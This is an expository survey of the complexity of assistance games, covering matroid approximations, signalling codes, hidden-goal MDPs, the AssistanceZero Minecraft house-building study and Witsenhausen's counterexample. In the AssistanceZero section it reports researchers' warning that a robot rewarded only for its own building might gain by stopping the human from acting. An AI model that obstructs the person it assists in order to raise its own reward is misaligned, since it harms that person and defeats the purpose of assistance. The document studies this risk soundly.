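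In most assistance games, the human's actions also do useful work. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that returns still diminish in a one-round game of this kind. They represent a robot policy as a set of pairs (aᴴ, aᴿ), each giving the robot's response aᴿ to a human action aᴴ. A set is allowed if no human action appears in it twice. The allowed sets form what they call the assistance matroid. A matroid is a family of sets in which every subset of an allowed set is allowed, and any allowed set can gain some element of a larger allowed set and still be allowed. The largest allowed sets contain one pair for each human action, so they are complete robot policies. The six-dish game has six pairs and nine complete policies.

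For a human with preference θ, the value of a set S of pairs is

V_θ(S) = max over (aᴴ, aᴿ) in S of r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

because she can choose the action that leads to the best result. A new pair helps only if it beats the best pair already in S, and the best pair can only improve as S grows. Returns therefore diminish for every θ, and also on average over all preferences.

However, the greedy algorithm can do worse here than in maximum coverage. *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization* (Buchbinder and Feldman, 2024) reports that the greedy algorithm guarantees only half the optimum under limits such as one response per human action. Suppose a human wants either soup or salad, with equal probability. She chops vegetables or boils water, and the robot then makes one of the dishes. Soup works after either action, but salad needs chopped vegetables. The algorithm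 may start with "make soup if she chops", which is as good as any other first pair. The robot then can't make a successful salad, so the probability of success stays at 1/2. The optimal policy is to make salad if she chops and soup if she boils water, which always succeeds.

More careful methods get back to 63%. One of them gives every pair a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights for each human action add up to 1. If the rewards are 0 or 1, it scores each preference by the total weight of the pairs that would satisfy it, capped at 1. A computer can find the weights with the best average score in polynomial time, and that score is at least the value of the best policy. The computer then draws one response to each human action, using the weights as probabilities. If the pairs that satisfy a preference have a total weight of w, the draw misses all of them with probability at most e⁻ʷ.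 The players therefore keep at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the score on average. The same method works for other rewards, with a separate score for each reward level.

In the six-dish game, the computer might give kits A and B equal weights of 1/2 after each object. Every dish then has the maximum score. Half the time, the draw assigns different kits to the two objects, and the policy always succeeds. Otherwise, it assigns the same kit twice, and the policy succeeds half the time. The average success rate is 3/4. The computer can repeat the draw and keep the best result.

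Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a related method for players who learn over many rounds. Buchbinder and Feldman found an algorithm that uses no randomness and has a guarantee as close to 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as desired. The previous best guarantee for an algorithm without randomness was 50.08%.

A guarantee of 63% can still be weak. In the six-dish game, the robot gets 67% of the optimum by ignoring the human and preparing kit C. The guarantee also assumes that rewards are never negative, and it depends on where the reward scale starts, because adding 1 to every reward makes any policy's share of the optimum look larger without improving the policy.

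The guarantee also relies on the players having the same reward. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) considers a sender who wants to influence a receiver with different interests, and reports that when the number of messages is limited, getting within any constant factor of the sender's best result is NP-hard in general.

### Stating the preference directly

If the human has a free signal for every preference, the game becomes an MDP once she reveals θ. Solving one MDP for each θ in advance takes polynomial time if the input lists Θ.

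In a one-round game where her action serves only as a signal, she needs at most one signal for each robot action, because she can tell the robot what to do. With three signals in the six-dish game, she could ask for kit A, B or C. Maximum coverage is hard only when there are fewer signals than sets and fewer signals than elements.

She can also combine signals over several steps. If she could put down three objects in a row before the robot started cooking, she would have 2³ = 8 possible messages, enough to identify any of the six dishes. This can work even when Θ is far too large for an algorithm to go through one preference at a time. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible preferences. 1,329 yes-or-no signals are enough to identify any one of them.

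These signals must not delay the meal or waste ingredients, though. Otherwise, the players again have to decide which distinctions are worth making. The human must also be able to express her preference in the agreed code, which may be difficult if the preference takes more than a thousand signals.

### When useful actions reveal the goal

Sometimes the human can reveal her goal without doing anything extra. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which this makes the optimal policies easy to compute.

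In one example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, then the robot does. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1.

Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. If she wants the low shape, she must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she can start with either position, so she places it at the side half the time. If b is the prior probability of the low shape, then after a block at the side, the robot's belief in the low shape is

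b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is the most the robot can infer, even if it assumes the human never makes a mistake. In general, suppose two goals are possible, and the k actions that are optimal for the true goal are all among the m that are optimal for the other. The robot's belief in the true goal can then rise no higher than mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), where b is now the prior probability of the true goal.

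If b is below 1/3, the robot still considers the tall shape more likely after seeing a block at the side. With b = 0.2, for example, its belief in the low shape rises only to 1/3, so it puts the next block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts her block on top instead, the robot puts the next one at the side and again completes the tall shape, so she can't get the low shape with either move.

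A human who anticipates the robot's response can do better. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac first imagine her dealing with the robot just described, except that it sometimes makes mistakes. With b = 0.2 and Boltzmann-style mistakes at β = 1, this robot places its block at the side 34% of the time after she does, and 88% of the time after she puts hers on top. The expected rewards for her two actions are:

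| The human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

She should therefore place her block at the side for the low shape and on top for the tall one. A robot that expects her to reason this way can identify the shape from her first block, and together they always earn the maximum reward of 2.

This works because the game is action-separable. Let A*(θ) be the set of best actions for a human who reasons in this way, when her preference is θ. The game is action-separable at a given state and belief if two conditions hold in the limit where both players stop making mistakes:

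1. No action belongs to A*(θ) for more than one θ.
2. Every action in A*(θ) is free, meaning that it still allows the pair to earn as much as if the robot had known θ from the start.

The first condition lets the robot identify θ immediately. The second ensures that the human and robot lose nothing when she reveals it. They can't do better than they would if the robot knew θ from the start, so these policies are optimal for the whole game. One round of best responses finds them, in which the human responds to the naive robot and the final robot responds to her. Once a computer has solved the game for each known θ, finding the policies and checking the two conditions takes on the order of |Θ| · |Aᴴ| · |Aᴿ| steps.

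The theorem assumes that players make no mistakes, which isn't true of real people. The formulas in the paper imply that with b = 0.2, the human needs a β of just under 3 for a block at the side to convince the robot that she wants the low shape. With b = 0.01, she needs a β of about 270, so her choices must be almost perfect. With b this small, the naive robot is so confident about the tall shape that a human who wants it has little reason to prefer one action over the other.

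The six-dish game is not action-separable because, with only two objects, there are too few actions for each dish to have its own, even though an optimal code works for every dish. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work games in which one action fits several goals.

### Longer games

The one-round game is a special case of the full assistance game, so the full game is also NP-hard. If the input lists Θ and the horizon is polynomial, the coordinator can solve the full game by depth-first search in polynomial space, so the game is in PSPACE. We can prove that it is also PSPACE-hard by reducing from the formula game, in which two players take turns setting variables to true or false.

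Suppose the formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂", which must all be true. In the corresponding assistance game, the robot sets the first player's variables, and coin flips set the second player's. The preference θ is one of the clauses, chosen at random. After each variable is set, the human either waits or makes a claim. A claim ends the game, with a reward of 1 if the latest variable makes her clause true and 0 otherwise. There is no discounting.

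The state needs to contain only the latest variable and its value, so the tables are small. As long as the game continues, the human has only waited, so she can't tell the robot which clause she has. The robot must therefore set its variables in a way that works for every clause. The expected reward is 1 exactly when the first player can force the whole formula to be true. The coin flips are as hard to handle as a hostile opponent, because any sequence that makes a clause fail lowers the expected reward below 1.

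For example, suppose the clauses are "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂". If a coin flip sets x₁ first, the robot can give x₂ the opposite value, and the reward is always 1. If the robot has to set x₁ before a coin flip sets x₂, one clause is true immediately and the other becomes true half the time, so the expected reward is 3/4.

The multi-step assistance game is therefore PSPACE-complete, even though both players see the whole state and θ is the only private information. It is easier than a general Dec-POMDP unless PSPACE equals NEXP, but in the worst case it is as hard as a POMDP.

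This argument is about exact solutions. With thirty coin flips, a robot that fails on only one of the billion possible sequences loses almost nothing. Good approximations may still be hard to find, because the one-round result already makes it NP-hard to guarantee more than 63% of the optimum. The methods that achieve 63% apply to a single round, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a fixed preference to future work.

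## Does assuming a fixed model of the human make the robot's problem easy?

The players in an assistance game have to find two policies that fit each other. Many researchers simplify this by fixing the human's policy in advance. They might learn that policy from recordings of people, or assume that the human does whatever would be best if she were working alone.

As *AssistanceZero* reports, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a POMDP, known as an assistance POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the robot observes s and the human's actions. If π(aᴴ | s, θ) is the probability that the human takes action aᴴ, the robot updates its belief with

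b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π(aᴴ | s, θ).

With a fixed model of the human, the robot chooses only among its own actions. In the kitchen with ten recipes and four actions per player, it has four choices per step, compared with about 4.2 million for the coordinator.

Assuming a fixed model of the human makes one-round games easy. In the six-dish game, the robot can find the best kit for each object by checking every combination of two objects, three kits and six dishes, which takes 36 look-ups. With sixty dishes it takes 360. Choosing the best code is NP-hard in general, but the robot doesn't have to choose one here because the human model already contains a code, whether good or bad.

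The POMDP stays small only if the human model needs little memory. If the human's actions depend only on the current state and θ, the POMDP has |S| · |Θ| hidden states. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with cognitive limits, whose actions also depend on a hidden mental state that can grow from step to step. The assistant must also track a belief about that mental state, and standard planning methods often struggle with such large belief spaces.

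### What the robot gives up

A fixed human model can include reactions to the robot's actions, such as removing a block that the robot misplaced. But the model doesn't change when the robot adopts a different plan, unlike models in which the human responds to the robot's plan through her Q-values. So if the robot becomes better at learning, the human won't start teaching in response.

In the six-dish game, choosing a spoon or a fork doesn't affect the cooking, so a human who ignores the robot has no reason to prefer either. If she picks one at random, the robot learns nothing from her choice and can do no better than always preparing kit C.

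The robot learns something from the human's useful actions, but only up to a limit, and the limit that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found in their two-shape example applies to any number of goals. Suppose the robot expects the human to act as if she were alone and to make no mistakes. After she acts, its belief in each goal that the action suits is proportional to the goal's prior probability divided by the number of equally good actions for that goal. For example, chopping onions might be the only good first step for soup, one of two for curry and one of three for stew. If the robot starts with equal beliefs, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so its belief in soup rises to 6/11, or about 55%, which is the highest a human who wants soup can raise it with her first step.

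Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects the human to teach it responds more strongly to what she does, which gives her more control even if that expectation is inaccurate, as it may be with real people. Their evidence is a simple block-building example, and they did not test the claim with people.

### Hidden goals

The robot still has to plan without knowing θ. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues studied how hard this is. In their hidden-goal MDP, a human and a robot take turns acting. The human has one goal from a finite set, and the robot sees everything except that goal. Her policy is fixed but need not be good, and it gives the probability of each action based on the current state and her goal.

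This looks much easier than a general POMDP, because the only hidden fact never changes and every human action may provide evidence about it. Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is nevertheless PSPACE-complete, even if the world itself is deterministic. It is in PSPACE because it is a special case of a POMDP. To show that it is PSPACE-hard, they turned the formula game into an assistance problem:

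1. Each clause of the formula is a possible goal, and all goals are equally likely.
2. The human and the robot take turns setting the variables. The human sets hers to true or false at random, whatever her goal.
3. The state records which variable comes next and a single bit v, which is 1 if the human's clause is already true and 0 otherwise.
4. Once all the variables have values, the reward is v.

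As in the proof for the full assistance game, the expected reward is 1 exactly when the robot can make every clause true, except that here it must be able to do so regardless of what the human does.

The robot can see v, but this doesn't help. If v is 1, the robot has already succeeded. If v is 0, the human's goal could be any clause not yet true, and the robot would have to make all of those true even if it couldn't see v.

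Suppose the clauses are "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ or not x₂", and the human sets x₁. If she makes it true, both clauses are true. If she makes it false, v stays at 0 whichever clause is hers, and the robot has to guess how to set x₂. The expected reward is 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4.

The proof depends on the human's choices being random, because nothing else in the problem is random after the start, and POMDPs with deterministic dynamics are only NP-complete, as Fern and colleagues note. The proof also requires that her choices carry no information about her goal. Fern and colleagues call the resulting problems "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones, in which people's actions usually reveal their goals.

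The proof also makes the transitions depend on the human's goal, since setting x₂ to true changes v only if her clause contains x₂. The definition of an assistance game doesn't allow this, but finding the best response to a fixed human is also PSPACE-complete under that definition. This follows from the PSPACE-hardness proof for the full assistance game, where the transitions don't depend on θ and the human can follow a fixed rule of waiting until the latest variable makes her clause true and then claiming the reward.

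### Help that the human can ignore

Fern and colleagues then looked for a model closer to everyday assistance. In a helper-action MDP, the robot offers help with one action before each of the human's moves. For each state and goal, some actions are acceptable to her. If the robot offers help with one of these, she takes that action and both receive a reward of 1. Otherwise she ignores the offer and takes an acceptable action she chooses herself, and both receive 0.

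One example is a robot that opens doors for someone walking through a building, and another is software that offers shortcuts to folders. Opening the wrong door or suggesting the wrong folder doesn't make the person's task any harder than it would have been without help.

A robot that knew the goal could make an acceptable offer at every step. The regret of a real robot, meaning the reward it loses compared with one that knows the goal, is therefore the number of offers the human refuses. How hard it is to plan the offers depends on how much choice the human has and on whether the world is random:

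| Acceptable actions per state and goal | World | What the robot optimises | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Random | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| At most k, for a fixed k of 2 or more | Deterministic | Worst-case regret | NP-complete |
| At most k, for a fixed k of 2 or more | Deterministic | Expected regret | NP-hard |
| One | Deterministic | Worst-case regret | Polynomial time |

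The first result has almost the same proof as before, but the world, rather than the human, sets variables at random. The human accepts every offer except possibly the last, which she accepts only if her clause is true.

In the second case, the problem is in NP because a plan for the robot is short enough to write down. For a given goal, the plan needs to branch only when the human refuses an offer, and then into at most k branches. A good plan leads to at most log₂|Θ| refusals, so each goal needs at most k^(log₂|Θ|) branches, which is polynomial in |Θ| for a fixed k. With 1,000 goals and k = 2, that is at most 1,000 branches per goal and a million in total. The problem is NP-hard because it can encode satisfiability. The robot sets all the variables of a formula itself, and it can avoid refusals for every goal only if its values make every clause true.

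If only one action is acceptable for each state and goal, the robot's offers don't affect where the human goes or what evidence the robot sees, so the robot can't gain by planning ahead. Fern and colleagues proved that the robot then gets the highest possible expected reward by always offering the action most likely to be acceptable, even in a random world.

To minimise the worst-case regret, the robot has to consider the whole tree of routes to the goals. Each endpoint of the tree has rank 0. A junction's rank is the highest rank among its branches, plus 1 if two or more branches share that rank. The rank of the starting point is the smallest maximum number of refusals that the robot can guarantee.

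Suppose there are eight rooms. If the human must pass three forks in a row, each splitting the remaining rooms evenly, the rank is 3. If the rooms are instead spread along one corridor, so that at each junction she either enters a room or walks on, the rank is 1. The robot can always open the door that leads further along the corridor, and she will refuse at most once, when she turns off into her room.

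### Why a short-sighted robot does well

Even when planning the best offers is PSPACE-complete, a simple rule performs nearly as well as the best plan. The robot keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the human has done, then offers help with the action acceptable for the largest share of those goals, weighted by their prior probabilities. This rule is myopic because it ignores how an offer affects later steps.

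Fern and colleagues proved that the expected number of refusals under this rule is at most the entropy of the goal distribution,

H = Σ_θ p(θ) · log₂(1/p(θ)),

where p(θ) is the prior probability of goal θ.

The proof shows that every refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. Let W be the total prior probability of the goals still on the list. Suppose the robot offers help with action a, but the human takes action c instead. She would have accepted a if it suited her goal, so the robot can remove every goal for which a is acceptable and every goal for which c is not. There are two cases:

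- The goals for which a is acceptable have a total probability of at least W/2. Removing them leaves at most W/2.
- They have a total probability below W/2. The goals for which c is acceptable can't have a higher total, or the robot would have offered c. All the remaining goals are among these, so their total is also below W/2.

W starts at 1, so after n refusals it is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal θ is always on the list, so p(θ) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ and therefore n ≤ log₂(1/p(θ)). Averaging this bound over all goals gives the entropy.

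With eight equally likely goals, the first refusal leaves at most four, the second at most two, and the third only one, so the human refuses at most three offers, however long the task takes. Over a hundred steps, she accepts at least 97. If one goal has probability 1/2 and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.4 bits, so she refuses at most 2.4 offers on average.

The rule also works with an inaccurate prior, but the limit rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the robot's prior is from the true one. A robot that knows nothing about the probabilities can treat all goals as equally likely, and the human will then refuse at most log₂|Θ| offers.

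No rule can do much better in every case. In the building with three forks, any robot has a 50% chance of opening the wrong door at each fork, so it averages 1.5 refusals, which is log₂|Θ|/2. Fern and colleagues left open whether a better rule could close the gap between this figure and the upper limit of log₂|Θ|.

This guarantee is compatible with PSPACE-completeness because it allows a few mistakes. In the hardness proof, the human accepts everything up to the last offer, so the hard part is determining whether the robot can also get the last unit of reward. Missing that unit hardly matters over a long task but can matter a great deal over a short one. If the task has only three forks, a limit of three refusals guarantees nothing, because the human could refuse at every fork.

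The guarantee also requires that refused offers do no harm. In the six-dish game, the robot prepares one kit and the meal either succeeds or fails. A robot needs other methods if it must act before it knows the goal and its mistakes take effort to undo.

For hidden-goal problems in general, Fern and colleagues combined Bayesian estimates of the goal with similar short-sighted rules, but without a comparable guarantee. They tested this approach with people in two game-like environments and on finding folders on a computer, and it substantially reduced users' effort. Searching further ahead improved results only slightly and took much more computation.

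### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* describes a much larger test. A human and a robot build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. Each of the site's 11 × 10 × 10 positions is either empty or holds one of nine types of block. Each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment. A correct change to the site earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

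There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The guarantee for helper-action MDPs doesn't apply here, because a misplaced block reduces the reward and someone has to remove it. Even if it did apply and all the houses were equally likely, the limit of log₂|Θ| refusals would be about 1,300, which is too high to be of much use in a game that lasts at most 1,500 steps.

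The researchers first fixed a human model that imitates recorded players, then trained a robot against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy by trial and error. The robot learned to build almost nothing. Its reward depended partly on what the human did, and even a sensible guess about the house was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the robot mainly learned that placing or breaking blocks tended to lose reward.

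Their own method separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. The search simulates many ways the game could continue, and it has to know how the other player will act and what reward will follow. In an assistance POMDP, both depend on the hidden θ, so the network learns to predict them:

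1. The search picks a promising robot action.
2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction of what she will do next.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the network's prediction of the house.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not yet explored, and uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come.

After many simulations, the robot favours the actions that the search tried most often. The researchers then train the network on the resulting games, which improves the next round of searches.

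The network predicts the type of block at each of the 1,100 positions separately, which takes 11,000 numbers instead of a probability for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These separate predictions can't represent that the walls are either all brick or all stone, but they are enough to calculate the expected reward of a single step because the reward is a sum over positions.

The researchers tested the robots on 1,000 games with houses that had not appeared in training:

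| Robot | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Tree search with learned predictions | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO rewarded the robot only for its own building. The researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because such a robot might gain by stopping the human from acting. The robot trained with tree search did just as well when tested without search, using only its trained network, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during testing.

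### Choosing the human model

Solving the POMDP well is useful only if the human model resembles real people. The researchers compared eight human models. Those trained purely to earn reward were far too good at building, completing 96% to 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people completed 42%. The model that best predicted people's actions only imitated them, and it completed 17%. A third kind combined imitation with tree search, and the version trained on all the recordings completed 44%.

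The reward-maximising models also produced the least helpful robots. Assuming a perfectly competent human may simplify a model, but it trained the robot to help someone more competent than any real person. The combined models produced the best robots.

With the chosen combined model, the simulated human needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with the robot. A robot trained to imitate a human helper, as developers fine-tune chatbots on examples of good answers, reduced the number only to 241.

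Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of these two robots, and with an experienced human helper. They rated the robot trained with tree search 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating robot 1.7 and the human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the tree-search robot than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, the robot often broke the other wrong ones itself.

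These results show that a large goal space need not make an assistance POMDP hard in practice. Houses have a lot of structure, so a person who outlines a foundation reveals much of the plan. The clauses in the hardness proof have no such structure, and the human's actions reveal nothing about them. The results don't guarantee the same for other games. They also don't show how close the robot came to the best possible policy in this one, because nobody has calculated that policy, but the human helper's higher rating suggests room for improvement.

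### Goals expressed in words

More recent systems deal with goals that are hard to list. *MindZero* (2026) trains a small model to generate several hypotheses about a user's mental state and update their probabilities after each action. The assistant plans for each leading hypothesis and weights the resulting actions by these probabilities. This is fast enough to replan as the user acts, but the weighting alone gives the assistant no reason to act to learn more.

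Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026) studied when an assistant should ask a question. They use a language model as the fixed model of the user, which again leads to an assistance POMDP. They describe exact planning as intractable, so their assistant looks only one question ahead. It lists a few hypotheses about what the user wants and simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each. It asks the question only if the expected improvement in its next action outweighs the burden on the user.

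In one test, the assistant planned household tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had not seen. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant also did about six percentage points better than one that always asked.

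Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated users with a different model from the one they gave the assistant, so the assistant's model of its users was imperfect. They have not yet tested the assistant with real people. They also point out that looking one step ahead is short-sighted. An assistant that judges each question only by how much the answer improves its next action can skip a question that helps only when combined with a second one.

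## What does team decision theory say about who must know what?

Team decision theory studies groups whose members share one objective but have different information. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed it as a model of organisations, and control theorists later extended it to systems that change over time. Its central concept is the information structure, which Mahajan and Mannan describe as who knows what about the system and when. The theory's best-known condition on information structures makes some team problems much easier to solve. Assistance games don't meet it, so something else must justify their reduction to a POMDP.

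### Teams that act once

In a static team, each member makes one observation and takes one action, and no action affects what anyone else observes. Suppose x is a random quantity, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Two members each get a reading yᵢ, which is x plus independent noise of variance 1, and each picks a number uᵢ. They want u₁ + u₂ to be close to x, but large actions are expensive, so the cost is

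(x − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

A pair of rules is person-by-person optimal if neither member can lower the expected cost by changing only their own rule. In this example, member 1's best response satisfies 2u₁ = E[x | y₁] − E[u₂ | y₁]. If member 2 multiplies their reading by a, the right-hand side is (1 − a) · y₁/2, because x and y₂ both have an expected value of y₁/2 given y₁. If both members use the same multiplier, then 2a = (1 − a)/2, so a = 1/5.

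Radner proved in 1962 that in problems like this one, where the cost is a smooth, convex function of the actions, any person-by-person optimal pair of rules is also the best pair for the team, under mild technical conditions. Convexity means that the cost of a compromise halfway between two joint actions is never more than the average of their costs. The cost is then shaped like a bowl, and a point where neither member can lower it alone is the bottom. If the cost is also quadratic and all the random variables are Gaussian, some optimal rules are linear, as *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes. Multiplying each reading by 1/5 is one such rule.

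This argument fails when the members choose from a finite list, because no choice lies halfway between a spoon and a fork. That is why the players in the six-dish game can get stuck, with the human always putting down a spoon and the robot always preparing kit C. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, identified this as the source of the difficulty. Finding a person-by-person optimal pair is relatively easy, but there is no simple way to tell whether it is the best pair.

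The finite problem is hard even without costs. Suppose a table lists the acceptable pairs of decisions for each pair of observations, and two members who can't communicate want rules that always lead to an acceptable pair. If each member has only two possible decisions, a polynomial-time algorithm can find such rules or show that none exist, because each rule is a list of yes-or-no choices and each pair of observations restricts only two of those choices. Tsitsiklis and Athans report that the problem becomes NP-complete if one member has a third option. They also proved that minimising an expected cost is NP-hard even when each member has two options and every cost is 0 or 1.

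The problem can be solved in polynomial time if one member knows what the other has seen. For each observation the less informed member might make, a computer can try every decision and check whether the better informed member could always respond acceptably. But Tsitsiklis and Athans showed that a little uncertainty on both sides makes the problem NP-complete. It is hard even when one member has three options and must consider three possibilities for what the other saw, and the other member has two of each.

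The human in an assistance game knows everything the robot has seen, so a static version of the game, in which both players act once and at the same time, would be easy to solve. The one-round game is NP-hard because the robot sees the human's action before choosing its own.

### Who affects whose information

The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed the intrinsic model to describe teams that act more than once. It treats every decision as made by a separate agent who acts only once, so a human and a robot who each act 20 times become 40 agents. If the human remembers at step 4 what she saw at step 3, the agent for her step 4 decision knows what the agent for her step 3 decision knew.

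One decision influences another if it can change what the later decision-maker knows, either directly or through other decisions. *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams* (2016) defines three kinds of information structure:

- **Classical:** every decision-maker knows the observations and actions of everyone who acted earlier.
- **Partially nested:** every decision-maker knows the observations and actions of everyone whose actions affect its own observations.
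- **Non-classical:** all other structures.

Partially nested information structures are also called quasi-classical. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, use a slightly weaker definition, in which the later decision-maker must know the information behind an earlier action but need not have seen the action. They call the structure strictly quasi-classical if the later decision-maker knows both.

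A single agent with perfect memory has a classical information structure. So does a robot that plans against a fixed human model, because the robot is then the only decision-maker. Every static team is partially nested, because no member's actions affect what another member observes.

These examples also show that a favourable information structure doesn't make finite problems easy. POMDPs have a classical information structure but are PSPACE-complete, and the static team problem is partially nested but NP-hard. The benefit of partial nesting is clearest in problems with linear equations, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

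### Why nesting removes the need to signal

Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu proved in 1972 that linear rules are optimal in linear-quadratic-Gaussian teams with a partially nested information structure. Their proof turns the problem into a static team.

Suppose a worker takes a reading y₁ of a machine and adjusts the machine by u₁ = γ₁(y₁). A second worker then measures y₂ = x + u₁ + v, where x is the machine's original setting and v is noise. The first worker's action affects the second worker's measurement, so partial nesting requires the second worker to know y₁ as well.

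The second worker knows the agreed rule γ₁, so they can calculate u₁ and subtract it from y₂. This leaves x + v, which doesn't depend on anyone's action. The pair (y₁, x + v) contains the same information as (y₁, y₂), whatever rule the first worker uses. The team can therefore treat the problem as static, and Radner's theorem gives it linear rules. With more workers, the same subtraction works one decision at a time.

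The first worker also has no reason to signal, that is, to choose an action partly for what it tells someone else, because the second worker already knows everything the first worker's action could reveal.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Four years before Ho and Chu's theorem, Witsenhausen had shown what can happen without nesting. His problem has two controllers who each act once:

- The starting state x₀ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
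- Controller 1 sees x₀ and chooses u₁, which moves the state to x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
- Controller 2 sees y = x₁ + v, where v is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and chooses u₂. The final state is x₂ = x₁ − u₂.
- The expected cost is k² · E[u₁²] + E[x₂²].

Controller 1 knows the initial state x₀ exactly, but moving the state adds to the cost, while controller 2 can move it at no cost but has only a noisy reading of it. The information structure is non-classical because controller 1's action affects that reading and controller 2 doesn't know x₀. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) attributes the problem's difficulty to controller 2 not knowing x₀. If controller 2 also knew x₀, controller 1 could leave the state unchanged, controller 2 could choose u₂ = x₀, and the cost would be zero.

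The standard test case has σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If controller 1 uses a linear rule that scales the state to x₁ = αx₀, and controller 2 makes the best possible estimate of x₁, the expected cost is

(1 − α)² + 25α² / (1 + 25α²).

The best choice of α brings this down to 0.96. But controller 1 can do much better by moving every positive state to 5 and every negative state to −5. The average cost of these moves is about 0.404. Controller 2 can then nearly always tell from the noisy reading which of the two values the state has, so it can cancel the state almost perfectly. The total cost is still about 0.404, less than half that of the best linear rules.

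Controller 1 uses control effort to make the state easier to read, much as the human in the kitchen sometimes gives up a useful move to show the robot her recipe. This gives the team a reason to use a code, and choosing a code is harder than choosing a multiplier.

Non-classical structures make signalling possible but don't guarantee that it is worthwhile. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, derived exactly when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, they are optimal for every positive k. If σ = 5, their formula implies that linear rules are optimal only when k is at least about 1.98, almost ten times its value in the test case. The information structure is the same whether or not linear rules are optimal. Lu and Li also cite Bansal and Başar's result that linear rules are optimal in similar problems if the cost contains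 no product of the two controllers' decisions.

Below the boundary, Lu and Li proved that no optimal rule for controller 1 can be described exactly by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. This helps explain why nobody had found a formula since 1968. The result doesn't rule out simple rules that come very close to the optimum.

### The finite version of the counterexample

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) proved in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* that a finite version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete. The input lists integer values for x₀ and v with their probabilities, and the problem is to decide whether some pair of rules keeps the expected cost within a given limit.

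Their proof penalizes mistakes by controller 2 so heavily that controller 2 must always cancel the state exactly. Controller 1 must therefore ensure that two different starting states never lead to the same reading. The starting states represent the elements of a collection of three-element sets. The possible noise values force controller 1 to shift all three elements of a set by the same amount, and to use different shifts for sets that overlap.

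The budget allows only shifts of −1, 0 and 1. Controller 1 can stay within the budget exactly when the sets can be split into three groups of non-overlapping sets, and the group with shift 0 covers every element. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete.

Olshevsky (2019), in *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem*, showed that even very rough approximations are hard to find. With n equally likely starting states and at most n² noise values, getting within a factor of n²⁻ᵋ of the lowest cost is NP-hard for any ε above 0. One-round assistance games seem easier to approximate, since polynomial-time methods can guarantee 63% of the best reward. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because when the lowest possible cost is close to zero, a plan's cost can be many times that minimum while exceeding it only slightly in absolute terms.

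### Where the assistance game belongs

We can classify the assistance game by checking each way an earlier decision can influence a later one. At any step, both players know all past states and actions, and the human also knows θ. Decisions at the same step don't influence each other.

| Earlier decision | Later decision | Does the later player know everything the earlier one knew? |
|---|---|---|
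| Robot | Robot | Yes |
| Robot | Human | Yes |
| Human | Human | Yes |
| Human | Robot | No, the robot doesn't know θ |

One failure is enough to make the structure non-classical. Giving the human a better memory or better sensors wouldn't help, because it is the robot that lacks information. The same is true of any game in which the robot learns about θ from what the human does. For the robot to learn this way, her action must affect its information, and it must not already know θ.

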